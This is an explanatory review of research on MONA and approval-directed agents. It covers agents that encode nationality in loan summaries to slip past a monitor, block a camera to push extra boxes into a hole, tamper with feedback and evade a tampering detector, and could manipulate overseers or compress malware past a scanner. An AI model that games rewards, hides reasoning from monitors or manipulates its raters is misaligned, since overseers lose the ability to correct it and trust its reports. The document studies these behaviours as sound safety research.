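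This experiment bears on Ngo's argument that rewards can penalize bad behaviour as well as approval can, if the overseer is equally able to notice it. Ordinary training and MONA used the same monitor, which was equally able to notice references to nationality in each. Under ordinary training, a summary that got past the monitor could still get credit for the correct decision that followed. Under MONA it couldn't, so the agent had no incentive to find such a summary. The team compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the treatment misses survives.

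However, that comparison may not fit this case. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. The developers suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model tend to avoid mentioning nationality in a loan decision, so it learned to use nationality indirectly even when mentioning it earned more reward. The later reward still explains why ordinary training reinforced the hidden information, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the agent to hide it.

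In an appendix to the revised paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the hack involved two coordinated steps. They gave the trained agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model, let it make the decisions, and calculated what share of the trained agent's reward was lost. For example, if the trained agent earns 0.4 and the untrained copy earns 0.2 from the same summaries, the share is 50%. They found a share of about 50% for MONA, whose agents wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them.

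For the ordinary agents, the share was low at first and rose to a similar level by the end of training. Early on, their summaries influenced the untrained copy almost as much as they influenced the agents themselves, so the hack needed no special skill in the second step. Later, the two steps became adapted to each other, as the agents learned to get more information out of their own summaries than the untrained copy could.

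Filan wondered why the MONA agents didn't do something similar by accident. A summary might happen to vary slightly with nationality, and the agent would then earn more in the second step by learning to detect the variation. MONA doesn't discourage this, because the decision is rewarded in the same step it is made. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak, or the model not good enough at decoding, and said harder optimization might still produce the behaviour. The MONA agents' fair decisions therefore depended partly on their summaries containing too little usable information about nationality.

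### The optimization horizon

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer hacks. It is a grid, usually 4×4, with an agent, at least two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves.

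If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the task doesn't end after the first box goes in, so the agent can push in both. An intended solution of 6 moves would earn $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$, and a hack of 16 moves would earn $2 - 0.16 = 1.84$. But blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to do it.

The team calculated a model policy that pushes in exactly one box, and based approval for each action on how well that policy would do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera gets no extra approval, because the model policy would still push in only one box afterwards. They then varied the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards the present choice. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning because it covers the whole task.

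A horizon cuts off more sharply than a discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away still counts for $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its value, while an agent with a horizon of 10 doesn't count it directly at all. The reward may still influence the agent indirectly. With a horizon of 2, for example, today's choice depends on what the agent expects to do tomorrow, and tomorrow's choice will depend on the day after.

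Farquhar and colleagues found that when the approval was accurate, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box. At longer horizons it began to block the camera, starting with the positions from which it could find this hack without looking far ahead. At long enough horizons it hacked from every starting position. The boxes, the camera and the approval were the same throughout, so lengthening the horizon was enough to bring the hack back.

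They also added random errors to the approval, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9. When the approval was less accurate, the agent often failed to push in any box at short horizons and needed to look further ahead. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the intended behaviour, and that the errors did less harm than he had expected.

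Lindner also acknowledged that random noise is a fairly benign kind of error. It makes the overseer's mistakes independent, so a dangerous plan of many steps is unlikely to be approved at every step. The noise experiments didn't test the harder case of a false belief that leads the overseer to overrate every step towards the camera. He considered it an open question whether real overseers have biases that sometimes reward preparation for a hack, though he expected that they mostly don't.

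In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is only a general guide, because a developer who doesn't know what the hack is won't know how many steps it takes.

A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less effective, either. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths with these rewards, and $\gamma = 1$:

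| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total over 1 step | Total over 2 steps | Total over 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends up with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends up with −91. If the 100 came from a hack, the one-step agent would have stumbled into it because the first step happened to look good. This is why Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of multi-step hacks. They argue that stumbling into a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, since few harmful long-term plans should look best at every step.

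The main results in this environment come from an exact calculation of the best actions. The team also trained neural networks there, with ten runs for each method. On average, the MONA agents learned to push in one box, and the ordinary agents learned to block the camera.

The researchers also started MONA training from a network that always hacked. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour about as fast as a new network did. Training can prevent a hack either by making the agent less likely to try it or by not reinforcing it when the agent does try it. This network tried the hack constantly at first, so the change must have come from the lack of reinforcement. In the coding task, the team also confirmed that MONA agents sometimes tried the multi-step hack during training without learning it.

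Ordinary training doesn't always produce a hack. In an earlier set of three runs on the grid, one ordinary agent never learned to block the camera. The team also built an auction environment where two agents bidding against each other repeatedly could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, but none persisted under ordinary training, and both methods led the agents to bid up to their limits. The team suspects problems with the training setup and reports the result as inconclusive. The experiments show that ordinary training can teach an agent to arrange its later rewards, but they don't provide an estimate of how often it will.

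### What the agent can still do within one step

In the coding task, an agent can write thorough tests and then cheat in the second step by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. This needs no preparation, so MONA doesn't change the incentive to do it. Agents occasionally cheated this way, and the team discouraged it with the penalty for long programs. Lindner told Filan that it happened more under ordinary training than under MONA, but he didn't know why.

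How much an agent can do in a single step depends on how the designers divide up the task. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. Christiano's defence of his 2015 design had the same limit, since months of planning for a spring campaign could all go toward getting one action approved. In the grid, a single move is an obvious step, but a developer who lets an agent work for an hour before anyone rates it has to estimate what it could do in that hour.

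The agent can also try to mislead the overseer within a step, which the theorem allows. Filan raised Ngo's example of an overseer who reads the first paragraph of a novel, imagines the rest of the book, and approves of the paragraph because the propaganda in the imagined book influences her. Lindner accepted that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it because the agent would already need to be planning the manipulation.

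Filan answered with a scenario that didn't require such a plan. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that would make its overseer slightly woozy and more generous. The overseer predicts that she would approve of the results, takes this as a good sign, and approves the action now. Training then moves the system a little further towards intoxicating her. Lindner had no argument against this scenario but thought it unlikely in practice. He attributed the problem to the overseer's prediction, which lets the later reward influence her present approval.

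Filan concluded that an overseer is safest when she knows either very little or a great deal about the hack. She has no reason to approve of the preparation if she doesn't foresee the high reward, and she disapproves if she understands how the agent would get it. The danger arises when she correctly predicts a good-looking result but not the objectionable way the agent achieves it. For example, she might approve of setting up a company because she expects it to make money, without foreseeing that it will do so by fraud. Lindner agreed with this description but expected overseers to be in this middle position only rarely. None of the three experiments used human overseers, so they can't show how often people would be in that position.

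The experiments are also short and artificial. The two experiments with language models last only two steps, and the one with longer tasks takes place on a small grid. Lindner called the lack of realistic demonstrations the biggest gap in the work, and said nobody would build a coding agent the way the team had. When the project began, language models explored longer tasks too poorly for this kind of training to work well.

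Farquhar and colleagues measured what their agents did and what affected it, but didn't examine the computation inside the networks. When a MONA agent writes a neutral loan summary, it may not be representing the later decision, or it may represent that decision in detail but not use it to choose its words, because training never rewarded doing so. The test with changed nationalities would give the same result in both cases.

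## 2025 to 2026: How far approval can depend on outcomes

The case against approval-directed agents starts from the premise that overseers rate actions by the consequences they expect. In the main MONA experiments, nobody calculated approval from an action's actual results. But an overseer who wants more accurate ratings can consult better forecasters, run a simulation, or wait to see what happens. Each option changes which results the agent benefits from causing, so the premise can hold to different degrees.

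### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways an overseer can decide her ratings, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The example of the shop assistant that left returned goods out of the sales report can illustrate them. Suppose the owner gives a final rating at the end of the month, and the altered report would mislead her into giving a high one. She now has to decide how much to approve of the report.

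1. She predicts how she would finish the month's work herself, and asks whether this report would help. It wouldn't, because she would order the wrong stock. The assistant has a reason to take only steps that fit a plan she could carry out, which is very safe but very restrictive.
2. She predicts how useful the report will be if the assistant carries on with the work, without seeing what it does next. The assistant has a reason to take steps whose point she can see, including some she would never have thought of. The team used this method in its main experiments and expects it to be the right one in many cases.
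3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on her final rating. A trader may realize that the altered report will please her and bet on a high rating without telling her why. The assistant has a reason to do whatever the forecasters expect to score well.
4. She finishes the month's work herself in an accurate simulation and bases her approval on the result. The altered report misleads her in the simulation too, so it scores well. The assistant has a reason to start any hack that she would complete without noticing.
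5. The assistant finishes the work in the simulation. It has a reason to prepare any hack that works there. It gains nothing from tricks that depend on something missing from the simulation, such as a real accountant who never checks returns.
6. The assistant finishes the work in the real shop, and the owner calculates her approval from the final reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The assistant has a reason to do anything that raises that reward, and MONA no longer differs from ordinary training.

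The owner cares about consequences in all six cases. When she predicts them herself, only those she can imagine can affect her rating. Once she relies on forecasters or simulations, a result can raise her rating even if she doesn't know how it came about. Oesterheld's model has a similar divide between an overseer who rates the action and one who counts the money.

Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it. This could help her understand more plans, but they warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Their ordering of the six methods is based mostly on reasoning. They tested one method that depends on outcomes and left it to others to test the whole range.

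### A frozen model finishes the task

For this test, Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which training never updates, and that model accepted or rejected the application. The reward for its decision served as the approval for the summary, replacing a monitor's rating of references to nationality. The agent still learned from one step at a time.

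This arrangement prevents the agent from developing a code with its later self, since another model makes the decision that counts. But reward hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Changing only an applicant's nationality changed the decisions.

An agent with ordinary training needed to change its wording only slightly between two summaries of a loan application. The applicant was a teacher who earned \$61,468 a year, spent \$61,113 and wanted to borrow \$5,000. When the application listed her as Welsh, which made the correct answer "accept", the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it listed her as English, which made the correct answer "reject", the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned her nationality.

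Such a code can work on a frozen model that doesn't decode it. Suppose the model accepts 80% of applications with cheerful summaries and 20% of those with gloomy ones, because tone affects its decisions. An agent that matches the tone to the nationality gets the right decision 80% of the time, for an average reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The most it can expect without using nationality is 0.4. The agent gains from the hack immediately, so a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive.

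The frozen model stands in for the owner who finishes the work in a simulation, and the agent nudges it towards completing a hack. The result confirms that MONA's protection depends on where approval comes from. The theorem about control incentives assumed that later events don't affect approval, but in this experiment they did. The experiment covers only one task, though, and a person might be harder to influence through tone than Gemini 1.5 Flash was.

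### Rating an action the agent did not take

An overseer can also keep an action's effects out of its rating by rating a different action from the one the agent has just taken. Christiano had suggested that Hugh could rate actions Arthur hadn't taken, and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a training method. The paper, from a DeepMind team that included Ngo, dealt with agents that tamper with their feedback.

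At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, asks the overseer to rate the second, and learns only from that rating. If the first action interferes with the ratings, the interference affects the rating of whichever action was drawn second.

Suppose the shop assistant can either send a discount offer, which the owner rates 0.6, or alter the rating form to add 0.5 to every score, which she rates 0.2. Suppose it currently alters the form half the time.

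| Which action the owner rates | Average score for the offer | Average score for altering the form | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | Altering the form |
| A separately drawn action | 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 | The offer |

With separate draws, both scores rise by the same amount on average, so the offer keeps its lead of 0.4.

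The general proof takes a few lines. Write $k$ for the action under review, $\delta(s,k)$ for the overseer's true rating of it, and $c_{s'}$ for the amount that tampering adds in the state $s'$ that follows the action taken. The method adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ in proportion to the score multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the expected adjustment splits into two parts:

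$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by decreases in others. The remaining adjustment is the one the agent would make if tampering were impossible.

The proof requires tampering to raise or lower every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandizing, specifically raise their own ratings. Christiano's example of a hack that gives Hugh alien values is one such action. If the agent currently hacks with probability $p$, and the hack takes effect before Hugh enters his rating, the ratings in the earlier example give average scores of $p$ for hacking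 and $0.6(1-p)$ for doing nothing. Training makes hacking rarer if $p$ is below 0.375 and more frequent if $p$ is above it. The self-fulfilling loop that Christiano identified in Arthur's predictions can therefore reappear in training. The loop does little harm if the agent seldom hacks at first, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could also hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

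The researchers tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where agents collect apples. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in each pair represents a number, which the agent can change by pushing or throwing the blocks. The table shows how often each agent tampered and its average score on the task itself.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Task score |
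|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (same two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Rewards the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval and training myopically. Agents that learned from approval of the action taken threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to an apple but didn't go looking for them, as Ngo had predicted for myopic learners. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalizing from the size of the first improvement, because in another task the agent might come across many more opportunities to tamper, or a single action might accomplish much more.

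The detector had earlier caught another agent's tampering almost perfectly. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the differences between ordinary rewards and approval are large.

The approval in these experiments was accurate because it all came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards. A human overseer would find decoupled approval harder to give than ordinary approval, because she would have to rate actions using foresight, without seeing their results.

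Decoupling also wouldn't fix a rating that depends on the wrong thing. In the loan experiment with the frozen model, the approval reached the agent without being tampered with, but it rewarded summaries that led to profitable decisions. It would have rewarded a separately drawn summary in the same way.

### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Outcomes can influence overseers' ratings even without a simulation. In Filan's 2025 interview with Lindner, an overseer approves of an intoxicating chemical because she predicts her own later approval. Lindner said the outcome was "leaking into the approval feedback", and that a perfect simulator or a prediction market would have the same effect if people rated only the predicted result.

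He thought a simulation might still offer some protection. An overseer who watches herself take the chemical and then approve of everything may become suspicious, whereas one who has already taken it would no longer object. But this works only if the simulation shows her how the result comes about, and a market price shows her only how good the result will be.

Better forecasters can make her less safe. The agent gains from preparing the hack only if some traders spot it, because the price then rises and she approves of the preparation.

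Filan also described an agent that starts another optimizer, such as a computer program, a company, or a person with instructions. The overseer can check the optimizer's goal and correctly expect it to succeed, but she can't tell how it will do so. Suppose the shop assistant proposes hiring a marketing agency that charges for each good review. The owner approves because she expects more good reviews, and the agency writes a few hundred under false names. She would have refused if the assistant had directly proposed writing fake reviews.

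The assistant in this example can be completely short-sighted. It takes one action that its overseer rates highly, and the agency then searches for ways to achieve the outcome. Precautions that limit the assistant's own horizon don't apply to the agency. Filan considered a rule against approving of new optimizers, but thought it would be hard to apply because so many things count as optimizers, including a friend one asks for help. Lindner replied that the overseer in such a case approves in advance of anything that achieves the stated result. He called this the key problem in designing approval and said his team had no general answer to it.

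Lindner's broader defence against Ngo's argument was that a manipulative policy may be optimal under MONA but still unlikely to emerge from training. The distinction is reasonable because training improves an agent gradually and may never reach the best policy. Suppose the owner would rate an honest advertisement 0.60 and a skilfully manipulative one 0.90, but clumsy manipulation would put her off and get 0.55. An agent that starts out honest and changes in small steps will learn to avoid manipulation. But if slight flattery gets 0.61 and a little more gets 0.63, training can lead the agent all the way to 0.90 without the agent planning anything. Filan offered the chemical as an example of such a path.

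Whether Lindner is right depends on how overseers rate the first small steps towards manipulation, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In the coding task, MONA agents sometimes tried writing trivial tests but didn't learn to do so, because the rater slightly preferred better ones. In the loan task with the frozen model, the agent quickly learned the hack, which was also optimal under a myopic objective. A short horizon alone therefore can't make hacks as unlikely as Lindner's argument requires. The overseer must also find early steps towards a hack at least slightly odd, and no experiment has yet measured how often human overseers do. An agent built on a language model may also skip clumsy early attempts at manipulation, since it has already been trained on a great deal of skilful persuasion.

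### What an overseer's understanding costs

The safest kinds of approval restrict the agent to plans that make sense to its overseer, and some excellent plans don't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can at least match her. Suppose an expert follows policy $\pi$, and approval for an action equals the reward she would go on to collect if she took over afterwards. In each state, the MONA agent picks the action with the highest

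$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')],$$

where $V_\pi(s')$ is the total reward she would collect from the next state onwards. One of the available actions is the one she would take herself, which is worth $V_\pi(s)$, so the agent's choice is worth at least as much. A standard theorem extends this from a single choice to the whole task, so the agent earns at least as much reward in total as she does. An imitator with perfect skill would only equal her.

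For example, suppose the owner would earn 70 by choosing the next step and doing the later work herself, or 80 by starting with the assistant's suggested step instead. The assistant takes the suggested step. It would pass up a step that would earn 200 if the assistant did the later work but only 60 if the owner did, because she wouldn't know how to follow it up.

Farquhar and colleagues use a move in Go to illustrate what MONA might lose. In March 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. The team thinks MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because the move's advantages surprised human experts. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, a strategy that earns a high reward but that nobody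 understands may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Recordings show that Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it and thought hard about it when he came back. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp the idea. Filan thought people had found AI programs' new opening moves harder to accept. An opening move may look wrong until a player works through the next ten moves and finds that each natural reply fails. An overseer who looked ten moves ahead, or an agent with a horizon of ten moves, might therefore find many of these moves, even though a game lasts about 200.

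To find out, he suggested training a program like AlphaGo with approval from a model of a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but much weaker than a professional, and measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. He expected such an amateur to undervalue Move 37, though the best human players of 2016 might not have. Lindner liked the idea and added that a team of experts could debate each move before rating it. He thought open-source versions of AlphaGo made the experiment feasible for a graduate student.

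Lindner was optimistic because people can often recognize good ideas they couldn't have produced. He sometimes reads a student's research proposal that he would never have thought of and decides that somebody should definitely do it. He expected agents that learned from such judgements to become much better researchers than he is, but he didn't claim that they would match the best results of outcome-based training with a correct reward. Filan pointed out that cautious overseers may reject good ideas. If an AI system proposes a strange business plan and a simulation predicts excellent results, an overseer who distrusts the simulation may turn down a very good plan, but if she trusts it, she may approve a hack.

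In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They advised developers to try better monitoring first. They imagined an agent that is told to make money and starts emailing ransomware, which a scanner for malicious code would probably catch. But if ordinary training penalized the agent each time it was caught, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA wouldn't reward this, since compressed code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. The team expected MONA's loss in performance to be worth accepting once developers could no longer reliably detect such behaviour, or where even rare failures would be intolerable.

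### A learned overseer

Most of the evidence so far comes from approval that is either perfect or randomly wrong. Real developers would probably train a model to imitate an overseer, and the model's errors would follow patterns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) began to study approval from such a model, using the grid where an agent can block a camera and push two boxes, instead of one, into a hole.

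Heath, an independent researcher, first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data, without repeating the full training runs. He then trained new agents with several kinds of approval, including two learned kinds. His learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers that take the time step, the state of the grid and the proposed action as input. One estimates the probability that the agent will eventually do what the designers intended, and the other estimates the probability that it will eventually hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

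| Training | Hacked | Did what the designers intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (new run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with the learned overseer did neither in about 88% of episodes, so it mostly failed at the task. It learned from one step at a time, and its overseer had learned from 512 examples. Heath also tried a horizon of four steps, larger sets of examples, and training runs of 768 to 3,072 steps. None of the settings with learned approval brought back frequent hacking, and in all of them the usual problem was that the agent hadn't learned the task.

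This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The new run was about 650 times shorter than the original ones, and most settings had only one run. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to block the camera. He also says the classifiers may have been too poor to teach the agent anything.

A longer run would still not test MONA against hacks that the overseer can't recognize, which it was designed to prevent. Heath's overseer can recognize the hack because one of his classifiers is trained specifically to detect the path to it. A better test would use a learned overseer that predicts success without training on any examples labelled as hacks. Such an overseer might learn that blocking the camera tends to precede high scores, and the danger is that it would then predict a good result without detecting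 what is wrong with it. Heath suggests testing approval based on simulated outcomes next, with either the overseer or the agent finishing the task.

An unreliable overseer can be worse for safety than no overseer. In the original experiments on this grid, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents that received no approval hacked less than agents that received very inaccurate approval, though they needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

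Language models provide larger-scale evidence about learned judges, though not about MONA itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, covers models that write one reply at a time and receive a score from a model of people's preferences. It reports that training on that score alone at first improves results on a separate evaluation and then makes them worse, while the score keeps rising. The same happens when training covers whole conversations, and some of the tricks are the same, such as asking several questions at once. In the single-reply version, the model learns to exploit the judge even though the judge has no information about what a reply leads to.

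## 2019 to 2026: Whether trained networks search internally, and for what

The last premise of the objection to approval-directed agents is that a capable enough predictor may itself search for outcomes while working out what a rating will be. This premise concerns what happens inside agents, whereas the MONA experiments measured their behavior. In 2019 the case for the premise was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since looked inside several networks and found planning in some of them.

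### Why training might favour a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that behaviour alone can't settle whether a model is a learned optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. For example, a bottle cap, which does no searching itself, keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would.

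One reason for training to favour a learned optimizer is that a search can adapt to situations nobody prepared it for. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model. Suppose training can apply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, and the work consists of $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Building a model that applies $x$ bits of search of its own costs training $f(x)$ bits. Training spreads what is left over all $N$ situations, so each one receives

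$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

With the invented figures $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, if the shop assistant faces 2 kinds of situation, the best choice is $x = 1$, and nearly all of the 5,000 bits per situation come from training. If it faces 200 kinds, the best choice is $x = 100$. Building the search then uses the whole budget, but each situation gets 100 bits, compared with 50 if training had only tuned habits. In the model, the situations have nothing in common except that searching helps in all of them. This exaggerates the advantage of search, since the same few habits solve many of a shop's problems.

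A search can also be a short way to write down complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training that favours simple models might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze.

Other pressures work against search. A model that has to answer quickly does better with ready-made rules. Training methods such as gradient descent improve a model in small steps, so they may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues thought most networks of the time were collections of finely tuned heuristics. But they guessed that if anyone could train a plain Q-learning network to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

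The objective of a learned search can differ from the one used in training. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that tries to reach doors and an agent that tries to reach red things would then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that tries to reach red things navigates skilfully to the furniture.

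### A model that learns only from approval

Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely in models that have to understand people. People plan, so predicting them involves reasoning about planning, and a model that can do this may be able to use the same mechanisms to make its own plans. This applies to approval predictors, which by definition have to understand their overseers.

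*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes approval-based amplification, the form of Christiano's scheme in which each new model learns from the approval of a person assisted by the current model. Hubinger considers the approval signal entirely compatible with a short-sighted agent because it covers only one step. He adds that if developers could look inside the model and verify that it is short-sighted, they could use the method to produce Christiano's approval-directed agents.

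But the same signal rewards the model for fooling the person rating it. Hubinger thinks this could make the model more likely to hide facts from the rater. If the rating also depends on what the rater sees when inspecting the model's internals, the model may learn to make them harder to read. That would undermine the most direct way to find out whether the model contains a search.

Imitation avoids some of this because a perfect imitator of the assisted person would behave like HCH, which consists only of people. Approval training puts an approval-maximizing model between each person and the next, so assurance about the whole system requires assurance about every model in it. Hubinger mentions that developers could recover HCH by scoring each answer by how close it is to what the person would have said before seeing it. The model could then no longer suggest good ideas that the person would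 recognize but never have had.

Elsewhere in the overview, Hubinger doubts that prediction and optimization are easy to separate, because a model that can identify the best action for a given agent in a given state probably has to run some kind of optimization to do so. An approval predictor has almost the same task whenever its overseer rates actions by which one is best.

For instance, the shop assistant may predict how the owner will rate two window displays by estimating the takings from each, as she would. This is a small search using her ranking of outcomes, and it can stop once the assistant has made the prediction. The more worrying possibility is that the assistant has come to care about takings directly. Such an assistant would earn the same ratings as long as the owner's ratings follow takings, just as both maze agents earn the same reward while every door is red.

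### Short-sighted learners and far-sighted selection

Rewarding each action separately doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with deliberately simple tasks in which a learner could make its own future easier. In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

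| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should still defect, because only the present reward counts. The agent consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting, and a standard algorithm adjusted that number after each reward.

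Learners trained this way defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The researchers scored each learner only on its reward at the last step of each interval. Large populations then often learned to cooperate, giving up reward at each step for reward at the next, and did so more often when the intervals were short.

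A learner that has been cooperating earns 0 on the scored step because of its past cooperation, whereas a habitual defector earns −0.5. The selection step then copies the cooperator, although its own learning algorithm never favoured cooperation. This can happen even when the interval is a single step, because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step.

Cooperation didn't always require selection by an outer loop. Without one, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly experienced a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which hid the immediate advantage of defecting.

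The other simple task was to predict two random numbers, where the best guess is always 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Ordinary training produced learners that guessed 0, while population-based training often produced learners that guessed too high, which made their later predictions easier.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing a reader an article increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. In 20 trials, selecting among 20 recommendation systems by accuracy improved their predictions faster than training without selection, but it also changed the readers more. Among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks, those trained with selection changed readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

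The same thing could happen to the shop assistant. Suppose the company that makes it trains every copy on immediate ratings alone, but each month keeps the copies with the highest average ratings and discards the rest. Copies that have made their owners easier to please will tend to survive. The MONA theorem about control incentives applies to the training of each copy, not to the company's selection among copies.

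One remedy is to move the learners around, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, another benefits. In the two simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It didn't work well on the simulated news site.

None of this required the agents to plan. A single number can't represent the next step, let alone a strategy for influencing it. Selection can therefore produce behaviour that benefits later steps without any search inside the agent, and inspecting the agent would reveal no hidden plan.

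### A chess player that predicts ratings

Chess offers a close analogue of an approval-directed agent. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, rate every legal move. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move and estimated the chance of winning after it. The team then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion ratings. To play, the network predicts Stockfish's rating of each legal move and takes the move with the highest expected rating:

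$$a = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q^{\text{Stockfish}}(s,a)].$$

This is Christiano's rule with Stockfish as the overseer. Training never rewarded the network for winning a game, and the network chooses moves without using a search program.

| Player | Rating in a tournament among programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts Stockfish's ratings | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |
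| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it wasn't remembering the answers. The network came close to its overseer's ability without reaching it, as Christiano expected of Arthur.

The team also used smaller networks to compare training on ratings with training on imitation. A network that learned to predict the rating of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred solved 65.7%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position supplies about thirty ratings but only one preferred move. In this setting, approval was a richer training signal than imitation, as Hubinger had suggested it might be.

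The chess network could also choose highly rated moves and still fail to win. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, the team records a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate takes. The network also has no memory of its previous choice, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another, and sometimes end up with a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%.

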